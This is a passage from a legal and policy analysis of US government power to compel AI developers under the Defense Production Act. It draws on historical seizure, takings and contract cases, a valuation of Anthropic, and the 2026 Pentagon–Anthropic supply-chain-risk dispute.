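1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
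3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. A rated order for faster access to an AI model would fall into the first, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows such orders. A permanent seizure of a data centre might fall into the third, because Congress let the Act's requisition power expire. If the president ordered a developer to retrain a model, both sides would argue mainly about whether the Act covers retraining. The government would much rather show that it does than defend the order in the twilight zone.

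The union went on strike as soon as the Supreme Court ruled. Truman brought both sides back for talks from 5 to 9 June, but the talks failed, though the companies and the union offered to keep making the steel that the forces in Korea needed, according to his message of 10 June (Truman Library, 1952). Truman asked Congress for power to seize the mills, and Congress refused.

The mills stayed shut for about seven weeks. The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022), named after an insult that opponents aimed at Truman, finds that steel already produced was enough to meet demand. But the strike did some damage, since the Army closed its largest shell factory in July for lack of steel. The companies had sued to regain control of their mills, not to stop production, but their victory ended the arrangement that had kept the union at work.

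### The power companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The steel companies' case took less than two months, but electricity companies fought the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in court for almost five years. Congress created the TVA, a government corporation, in 1933 to build dams on the Tennessee River and sell the electricity they generated. The TVA competed with private companies but also wanted to buy some of their power lines.

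The first important lawsuit came from investors in a company that had agreed to cooperate. Alabama Power had signed a contract to sell lines to the TVA, and in 1934 a group of its shareholders, led by George Ashwander, sued to cancel the deal. In February 1935 Judge William Grubb ruled for them. He also barred 14 Alabama communities from using federal public-works money for their own power systems. Time reported that Senator George Norris, who had championed the TVA, said the injunction would "practically" nullify the whole TVA Act.

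The injunction lasted about five months, until an appeals court overturned it in July 1935. The Supreme Court upheld the contract in February 1936. Financial History (2022) concludes that the lawsuits hurt the TVA's power business, though disagreements over the terms of sale also kept the TVA from acquiring some of the lines. A partnership with an AI developer could face similar lawsuits, because the developer's management might agree to a deal that some of its investors would try to block.

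Nineteen companies brought a second, larger lawsuit in May 1936. President Roosevelt was then exploring whether the TVA and the private companies could share transmission lines. In December a judge issued an injunction that stopped the TVA from expanding its power business in the companies' territory. Roosevelt ended the talks on sharing lines because some of the companies taking part had helped to obtain the injunction, as he explained in his *Letter Discontinuing Conferences to Establish a Southeastern Power Pool* (Roosevelt, 1937).

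An appeals court lifted the injunction in May 1937, after about five months. The TVA had kept working in the meantime. By mid-1937 it was serving 32 local utilities and nine industrial customers, and its yearly revenue had doubled in three years to $1.68 million, according to Financial History. The companies had also asked for an order that would in practice have stopped the construction of dams, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee noted in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1938), but they never got it.

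In 1937 Congress made it harder for a single judge to hold up a federal programme. A new law required three judges to hear any request to block an act of Congress as unconstitutional, and allowed a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The TVA case, the first heard under this law, went to trial that November, and the TVA won two months later. Congress abolished the three-judge requirement for most such cases in 1976, so a developer today would usually need to persuade only one judge.

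The Supreme Court dismissed the companies' appeal in January 1939 by five votes to two. Time's *POWER* describes the lower court's view that losses from this competition gave the companies no legal claim. The Supreme Court agreed that the companies lacked standing because they had no right to be free from competition. Later rulings have made it easier for competitors to sue, but a developer would still struggle to challenge a national AI programme just because a public model had taken its customers.

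The same argument ended the lawsuits over federal power loans. The Public Works Administration, a New Deal agency, lent and granted money to local governments that wanted their own power systems, and private companies sued to stop the payments. Duke Power fought a loan for a dam in Greenwood County, South Carolina, from 1934 until it lost in the Supreme Court in January 1938. These lawsuits probably caused longer delays than the injunctions against the TVA, because a small town could not build without the money. The loan programme continued elsewhere in the country.

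Days after its court victory in January 1938, the TVA offered to negotiate for the companies' property, according to *Sale of Power Plant*, a newspaper report from the time. The dispute ended in August 1939, when the TVA and local governments bought the electricity business of the Tennessee Electric Power Company for about $78 million. The lawsuits had failed to stop the TVA, though they may have helped the company's owners get a better price.

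### Wartime seizures and Montgomery Ward

The US government seized companies during labour disputes more than four dozen times in the Second World War (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). Most of the companies made war materials, but Montgomery Ward was a retailer with about 600 shops and a vast mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated trade unions and the New Deal.

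In April 1944 Avery refused to extend a union contract as the War Labor Board had ordered, and workers in Chicago went on strike. Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to seize the company's Chicago offices and plants. Avery would not leave his office, so soldiers carried him out. A photograph of this appeared on front pages across the country, and in a Gallup poll about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. During the seizure, Avery could still run most of the business by telephone. The government asked a court for an injunction against the company but withdrew from the properties in less than two weeks, before the court ruled.

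When another strike began in December, Roosevelt sent in the Army, which seized Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities on 28 December. The government again went to court itself, asking a judge that same day to declare the seizure lawful and to stop the company's managers from interfering.

In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the government lost in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The law allowed the seizure of facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of useful goods, but none of the several dictionaries the judge consulted included shopkeeping under "production". In June an appeals court disagreed, holding that the word covered handling and transporting goods. A developer and the government could argue similarly over whether model weights are "materials".

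The January 1945 ruling did not end the seizure, because the Army kept the properties while it appealed. But the litigation did delay the changes the seizure was meant to bring about. According to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official history (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the War Department did little to put the union's main demands into effect until the appeals court ruled, partly because it feared harming its case. Workers waited more than five months and became bitter. The government returned the properties on 18 October 1945, while the case was still before the Supreme Court, which then ordered it dismissed because nothing was left to decide.

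Other wartime owners resisted without much success. S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made shells, rejected a War Labor Board order in August 1942 and refused to help the Army run its factories. The Army brought in a Texas maker of cotton-processing machinery, which ran the factories until the end of August 1945. The shell factory was in full production when the Army arrived and kept supplying shells, though the Army could eventually buy them elsewhere for less.

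Replacing a company's managers does not always work. The Army seized the plant of Air Associates, an aircraft parts company in New Jersey, in October 1941 after repeated strikes, and output soon returned to normal. At the War Department's urging, the directors replaced the company's managers. But within three months of getting the plant back, the company had fallen behind again, and it improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. The leaders of an AI developer might be much harder to replace than the managers of a parts factory.

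### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo fought a federal surveillance programme in 2007 and 2008, when almost nobody knew about it. The Protect America Act, passed in August 2007, let the government order companies to help it collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo received such orders that autumn and refused to comply because it thought they were unconstitutional.

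Yahoo's refusal forced the government to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles such matters in secret, to compel the company to obey, as the court's *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* shows. The court ruled for the government in April 2008 and refused to suspend its order during an appeal. Yahoo therefore began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. It lost the appeal on 22 August.

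The government had threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day, according to a statement by the company's general counsel, Ron Bell, quoted by PBS. A court document from May 2008 shows that the government wanted the fine to double every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week and about $894 million after nine, more than its profit for all of 2007. A developer that defied a court order under the Defense Production Act could face similar penalties.

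Yahoo withheld its users' data for about six months. Other companies joined the programme without waiting for the outcome, and leaked documents later showed that Microsoft had joined in September 2007. Yahoo also had no public support, because the case was secret and it could not tell its users that it was defending them. Apple's customers and engineers, by contrast, knew about its dispute with the FBI in 2016.

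### Losing bidders and cancelled contracts

Many long disputes between companies and the Pentagon involve willing companies. In a bid protest, a company sues because it wanted a government contract and did not get it. The best-known recent example concerned JEDI, a plan to spend up to $10 billion putting much of the Pentagon's computing on a single company's cloud.

The Pentagon meant to choose a company for its JEDI cloud contract in 2018, but complaints about the process delayed the decision until 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*. It chose Microsoft that October, and Amazon sued. According to AWSInsider's *DoD Kills JEDI Project* (2021), Amazon argued that Microsoft's plan failed a technical requirement for data storage and that President Trump had pressured officials because he disliked Amazon's founder, Jeff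 Bezos.

In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract while the case continued, on condition that Amazon deposit $42 million to cover the government's losses if the injunction proved mistaken. The injunction was still in force when the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, almost 17 months later. Nix and Capaccio (2021) quote the Pentagon's explanation that the contract had "long been delayed" and no longer met its needs. According to CRN's *Pentagon Shelves JEDI Cloud Contract Won By Microsoft And Appealed By AWS*, the Pentagon announced a replacement the same day that would use several companies. It did not sign the replacement contracts until December 2022.

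Amazon delayed this programme because it wanted to take part, and the delay was longer than any caused by a reluctant company in the earlier cases. When a government chooses partners by competition, the losers have a reason to sue, and a court can stop the work. Offering companies a profit therefore leads to some lawsuits, even if it prevents others. If the Pentagon had hired several cloud companies from the start, Amazon would probably have had no reason to protest.

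Contractors also sue over money after a project has ended. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a $4.8 billion contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, because the project was late and over budget. The Navy demanded $1.33 billion back, while the companies wanted to keep the money and claimed more than $1 billion in addition.

The case took 23 years, five trials and three appeals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. In 2014 the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft and services worth $400 million. The litigation caused no delay, because the Navy had already abandoned the A-12. F-18s took over its role, according to Time's *The A-12*.

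### How much time did the lawsuits cost?

The table separates the length of each dispute from the time during which a court, or the company's refusal, actually stopped something.

| Case | Length of the dispute | What stopped, and for how long | Did the programme continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA, shareholders' suit | 1934 to 1936 | Sale of power lines, about 5 months | Yes |
| TVA, 19 companies' suit | 1936 to 1939 | Expansion of power sales, about 5 months | Yes |
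| Federal power loans | 1934 to 1938 | Some local projects, for varying periods | Yes, elsewhere |
| Ken-Rad | 26 days in 1944 | Nothing | Yes |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | About 10 months, 1944 to 1945 | The union's main demands, more than 5 months | Yes |
| Steel | 55 days in 1952 | The seizure, permanently | No; a seven-week strike followed |
| Yahoo | About 9 months, 2007 to 2008 | Yahoo's own data, about 6 months | Yes |
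| Apple | About 6 weeks in 2016 | Access to one phone, about 6 weeks | The FBI found another way in |
| JEDI (losing bidder) | 2019 to 2021 | The whole contract, almost 17 months | No; the Pentagon replaced it |
| A-12 (money) | 1991 to 2014 | Nothing | The Navy had already cancelled it |

Of the reluctant companies, only the steelmakers ended a whole national programme in court. The others that caused a delay held up one part of a programme, usually for about half a year. These cases overstate how often companies resist, because historians and lawyers remember the companies that fought. Most of the wartime seizures produced no important court case, and very few of the Pentagon's priority orders lead to lawsuits. Belfield's fear of lengthy litigation is a weak reason to prefer partnership if the government has clear authority from Congress.

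The record is less reassuring for new kinds of order. Suppliers rarely contest priority orders, partly because the law on them is settled. No court has decided whether the president can make a developer retrain a model or surrender its weights. The steel companies won because no statute authorised Truman to seize their mills, and a developer would try to show that no statute authorised the order against it. A delay of half a year could also matter more for an AI programme. The TVA's dams were just as useful after a five-month injunction, but a model might be out of date after a similar wait.

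Slow work has delayed some programmes more than lawsuits have. The F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were nearly eight months late on average, with no court involved. An injunction is also public and the government can appeal against it, while officials may never discover that a developer has put its second-best researchers on their project. But Lockheed was a willing and well-paid contractor, and S. A. Woods's factory kept producing shells under a hostile owner, so these cases do not show that compulsion makes companies work more slowly than a badly designed partnership does.

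Refusing to bid causes a delay only if nobody else will do the job. South Korea waited more than four months after its first failed tender for a bid to build its computing centre, because every company had stayed away. When Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in 2018, citing its AI principles, the Pentagon still had Amazon, Microsoft and others to choose from. A frontier developer's refusal would therefore matter most if its model were clearly better than its competitors', and only while that lead lasted.

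## What does compulsion cost after a company has complied?

A developer that loses in court or decides not to sue has to obey the order. Whether the government must compensate it for the resulting losses depends mainly on whether the government has taken the developer's property or only told the developer how to use it.

A priority order under the DPA is normally not a taking, because the company keeps its property and gets paid for the work. If the order makes it lose more profitable customers, the company bears that loss. American courts have long been strict about compensating losses caused by government orders. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim for losses on coal sold at prices the government had fixed, because Congress had not plainly promised to cover such losses. In 1942 officials closed gold mines to free workers and machinery for the war, and the owners received no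 compensation because the government had never occupied the mines.

When the government takes property, it owes the market value, which is the price a willing buyer would probably have paid at the time. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this price excludes any value the property has only to its owner.

### A laundry and a coal mine

Market value is harder to apply when the government later gives the property back. In November 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and ran it for soldiers until March 1946. The Army kept most of the 180 employees and one of the owners as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for unusual damage to the machinery, but nothing for the customers it had lost.

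The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that rent was the right measure of compensation for the building and machines. But it held that the government must also pay for the temporary loss of the customer base, if the company could prove that a buyer would have paid for it. The dissenters pointed out that the Army had no use for the customers, but the Army had left the company no practical way to serve them.

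If the Army had bought the laundry outright, it would have owed nothing for the customers, because the owners could have started again elsewhere. But the Army only occupied it, and the owners could not sensibly build a second laundry when they might get the first one back within a year. A developer that lost its computing cluster for a year could make the same argument if it could not rent other chips. The Court limited the payment to what the customers were worth during the Army's occupation, so a developer whose customers moved to a competitor and stayed there would probably have to bear the later losses.

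In May 1943 the U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, flew the American flag over them, and told the managers to act as its agents. One of the mines, owned by Pewee Coal, lost $36,128.96 before the government returned it in October. A lower court awarded the company only $2,241.26, mostly for higher wages that the War Labor Board had ordered, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951.

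The justices disagreed about the reason. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that a government running a business should keep the profits and bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed thought it should pay only for losses its own actions had caused. The other four would have awarded nothing. Suppose a developer was going to lose $10 billion in a year, and federal control raised the loss to $12 billion. The government would owe the developer $12 billion under Black's rule and $2 billion under Reed's. Lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports a divided decision, which favours Reed's rule.

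### When is a secret property?

A government that copied a model's weights might argue that it had taken nothing, because the developer would still have its own copy. The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* is the best guide to whether that argument would work.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency could use this data to judge competitors' products and could publish much of it. The Court held that the data was property if state law protected it as a trade secret. It reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because others can't use it, so disclosure can destroy the property even if the owner still finds the data useful.

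But Monsanto could claim a taking only for data it had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the government expressly promised by law to keep trade secrets confidential. It had made no such promise before then. From October 1978 a new law set out how officials would use companies' data, and Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

Closed model weights, unlike published ones, should qualify as trade secrets because they are valuable and developers guard them. A developer that hands over a model voluntarily, for example for testing before release, should therefore get a written promise of secrecy first. Without one, it may have no claim if an agency later shares the weights. A developer ordered to hand over its weights has a stronger claim than Monsanto had, because it gets no benefit in exchange. The government might reply that permission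 to sell AI is the benefit, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

Compensation would depend on who used the copy of the model. If only the Pentagon ran it, on its own classified network, the weights would stay secret and the developer would keep its other customers, so a court might award little more than a licence fee. If officials gave the weights to a competitor, the developer could claim most of what the model was worth, though that sum might shrink quickly once a better model appeared.

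### The price of one developer

The government and an owner could disagree widely about what a company is worth, as two valuations of Anthropic show. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and on 3 December they reached $122.14. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported that this price valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion. Earlier that morning, when the price was only 3% lower, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, had put the value at $1.57 trillion.

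The two reports probably used different share counts, since the higher value implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83, which also implies about 18 billion shares. That value is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The same difference would explain why *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) reported a target of up to $1.02 trillion, while ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave $1.4 trillion. A government buying the whole company would have to pay for those rights too, so the higher figure is a better starting point.

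| What the government takes | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $1.57 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| A 5% stake | $79 billion | $110 billion |
| One year's use of the whole company | $28 billion | $220 billion |

The price of the whole company also depends on the date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. Across 18 billion shares, that adds about $500 billion to the price. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) puts the company's value at $380 billion in February, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against it. Buying it then would have cost about a sixth as much.

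Shareholders could demand more than the market price, since companies usually pay a premium to buy a whole competitor. The government could reply that even the market price is unreliable. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, about 6% of the fully diluted total, and nobody knows what price all the company's shares would fetch if sold at once.

The seizure would also change the company's value. If rumours of a takeover pushed the shares from $122 down to $90, the total would fall by more than $570 billion. Courts normally ignore a fall that the government's own project has caused, but the owners would have to show that the rumours, and not a competitor's new model, had caused it. The researchers would be harder to value. A friendly buyer would pay for a team it expected to stay, while the government might lose much of the team within weeks. The government could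 say that it should not pay for people it did not acquire, and the shareholders could answer that the seizure had driven them away. Both sides could cite *Kimball*, in which the Court accepted that good management can add value that survives a sale, but only as far as a buyer would pay for it.

A 5% stake is easier to value because investors trade small stakes every day. But at $110 billion, it is worth more than the $93.5 billion the whole public offering raised, so buying it on the market would push up the price. The company could instead issue about 950 million new shares. At the same price, the government would pay about $116 billion, but the money would go to a company it now partly owned. Existing shareholders would have less reason to object than if officials took their shares.

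The table's lower figure for a year's compulsory use is based on lost sales, less the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to EconoTimes, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If serving those customers cost $40 billion, a figure assumed only for this example, the company would lose $28 billion by giving them up. The higher figure assumes that investors expect to earn 10% a year on $2.2 trillion. The lower figure would be about right if the year of government control had no lasting effect on the company, and the higher one if it set the company's growth back by a year.

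Neither assumption is safe for a company growing this fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single later quarter. An annual estimate based on the latest quarter could therefore be far too low, but a court might reject any forecast of further growth as speculative.

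The government might also argue that a loss-making company has no profit to replace. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put Anthropic's losses for the year at over $80 billion. Most of this was probably not an operating loss, because EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's. The Court also accepted in *Kimball* that a business losing money can still have customers a buyer would pay for.

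### Agent Orange

The government need not reimburse a company for everything that goes wrong after it obeys. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon ordered the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies to strip the leaves from trees that hid enemy forces. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) reports that Hercules wanted all the business. The Federal Circuit (1994) recounts that the Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid, and that officials then used the DPA to make it supply the chemical under contracts signed in 1967 and 1968.

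The military set the formula and told the companies to identify the drums' contents only with an orange band. In the late 1970s veterans began to sue the makers, blaming a toxic by-product for their illnesses. The companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies had together spent more than $9 million on their defence. Both then asked the government to repay them.

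In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to make the government cover the companies' costs. The contracts contained no promise to do so, and the majority would not infer one, even for Thompson, which had acted under threat of fines. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from promising money that Congress has not provided, and other laws let them grant indemnity through formal procedures. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the companies should have a chance to prove an unwritten promise. The companies said they could not have bargained for a higher price to cover the danger, because the government knew more about it than they did.

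The Court treated Hercules and Thompson alike, although Hercules had wanted the work and Thompson had not. A willing supplier can refuse to sign until it gets indemnity in writing, as DuPont did before it built the plutonium works. A supplier under orders can ask for the same protection, but it cannot withhold its work to get it. Thompson had also claimed that the government took its property, but it dropped that claim early, so the Court never decided whether the Constitution required payment.

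### Late aircraft and informal pressure

Customers may also sue a company for putting the government first. Between 1965 and 1968, Eastern Air Lines ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late. Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, because its suppliers of engines and landing gear had put military orders first.

Few formal orders had told them to do so. Civilian and military aircraft had the same priority rating, and when the Pentagon wanted to remove it from civilian aircraft in 1966, the airlines and manufacturers objected. Officials agreed to keep the rating on condition that the industry filled urgent military orders first, and warned that companies that resisted would receive formal orders. The trial judge told the jury to excuse only delays caused by written orders, and the jury awarded Eastern about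 $24.6 million.

The Fifth Circuit overturned that verdict in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). The court held that both the contract and the DPA protected the manufacturer from liability for delays caused by informal pressure. It ordered a new trial because a jury still had to decide how much of the delay was due to the war and how much to the manufacturer's mismanagement. Eastern had sued almost six years earlier.

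### What section 707 protects

The Agent Orange makers and McDonnell Douglas relied on section 707 of the DPA. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* quotes the section's main rule, that nobody is liable for "damages or penalties for any act or failure to act" that results from obeying an order under the law. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. The table applies this rule to an AI developer.

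| What happens after the developer obeys | Does section 707 help? |
|---|---|
| A bank sues because its service became slower | Yes |
| A court later finds the order invalid | Yes, for what the developer did while obeying it |
| Someone the model has injured sues | Unsettled |
| The developer settles that lawsuit | The government need not repay it |
| Customers leave or researchers resign | No |
| A foreign court awards damages | Probably not |

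In *Hercules* the government argued that section 707 covers only claims from customers whose orders a company has delayed, and the Federal Circuit had agreed. The Supreme Court did not decide that question, because it found that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity" either way. The developer can use section 707 as a defence in court, but cannot use it to recover from the government what it pays if it loses or settles.

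Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to supply a model for choosing military targets, which the developer thinks makes too many mistakes for that use. An error then kills American soldiers. Their families generally cannot sue the government for deaths in military service, so they sue the developer, as the veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange. Under the government's narrow reading, section 707 would not bar their suit.

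The developer might still win with the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1988, four years after the Agent Orange settlement. It protects a company that followed the government's specifications and warned officials of any dangers that the company knew about and they did not. A developer with doubts should therefore put them in writing before it delivers the model. The defence suits a chemical with a fixed formula better than an AI model. An agency can order a model without certain restrictions, but it cannot specify how the model will respond to every situation, so the families could argue that the fatal error came from the developer's own design.

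A developer in this position is safer with a formal order than with a hint from an official. McDonnell Douglas could point to a government policy known across the industry. A company that gave in to a private threat and signed an ordinary contract might struggle to show that it had obeyed an order. An official's spoken assurance that the government will cover any losses would also offer little protection after *Hercules*.

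### Nexperia

Two European governments have recently taken control of companies without buying them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, and Karremans feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. Within about a week, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Nexperia's own executives had asked the court to intervene.

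On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

By then the company had split in practice. The European side had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, saying it had not been paid. The court's measures stayed in force after the minister's order ended, and in February 2026 the court ordered an inquiry into how Nexperia had been run and kept Zhang out of office. Wingtech has threatened to claim up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty.

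Even if Wingtech wins nothing, the takeover was expensive, and carmakers with no part in the dispute bore much of the cost. American AI developers depend on chips from Taiwan and sell their services around the world, so a takeover of one of these developers could also provoke retaliation from other governments.

### British Steel

Britain's takeover of British Steel has kept production going but has been expensive. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, said the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were losing about £700,000 a day, and it stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them running. On 12 April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct British Steel. Officials bought coal and iron ore and kept the furnaces lit, since they are very hard to restart once they cool. That June British Steel won a £500 million contract to supply rails to the state-owned Network Rail.

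The government had spent more than £350 million on British Steel by the end of January 2026, or roughly £1.2 million a day. Some of that money paid for stocks of raw materials and old bills, so the total does not show that the state ran the works worse than Jingye did. Compensation has been a much smaller worry. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told Parliament in April 2025 that the company's market value was effectively zero, so nationalising it might cost almost nothing at first. A year after the takeover, Jingye still owned British Steel while taxpayers paid to keep it open.

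## What happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in 2026?

The Dutch and British governments took control of companies whose production they wanted to keep. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on new terms, but banned the models instead. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on the ban. Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin sets them out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

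### An agreement with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it signed its two-year agreement with Anthropic. By then it had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic restricted Claude by training it to refuse some requests and by including a usage policy in its contracts. The Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy because it could not see how the Pentagon used a model after delivery.

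In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

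Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also thought that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on both subjects, and newspapers reported what each side wanted.

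### Two threats and a refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The designation lets an agency exclude the supplier. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

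Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, because using the DPA would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The threats do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But it is hard to see why the Pentagon would force a company to supply models it thought the company might sabotage.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying it could not "in good conscience" agree. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether the act lets the president remove a developer's restrictions. James Baker has observed that a power the government might have can be enough leverage in a negotiation, but it was not enough to make Anthropic agree.

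### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

About an hour before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and some other agencies, however, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

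Besides refusing to buy Claude, Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, a military supplier, from renting computing power to Anthropic. It could have crippled Anthropic even if Anthropic had never sold anything to the government.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael set out the case in a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had called Anthropic a "hostile party" two days earlier, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

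Michael's memo gave several reasons for the designation. Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and had criticised the Pentagon through the press during the negotiations. Michael feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation that, according to media reports, was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

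### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress has assigned challenges under them to different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code is a defence procurement law that covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The law firm Jones Walker describes it as the narrower of the two. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to agencies across the government. A supplier excluded under section 4713 must challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

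| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the court reviewed | Both social media posts and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
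| Early ruling | Injunction, 26 March | No stay, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which suspended both posts and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that everyone agreed the Pentagon could look for a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

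The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2008 when it put the Navy's sonar training ahead of protecting whales. The D.C. Circuit did agree to hear the case quickly, and both sides argued it on 19 May.

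### The California judgment

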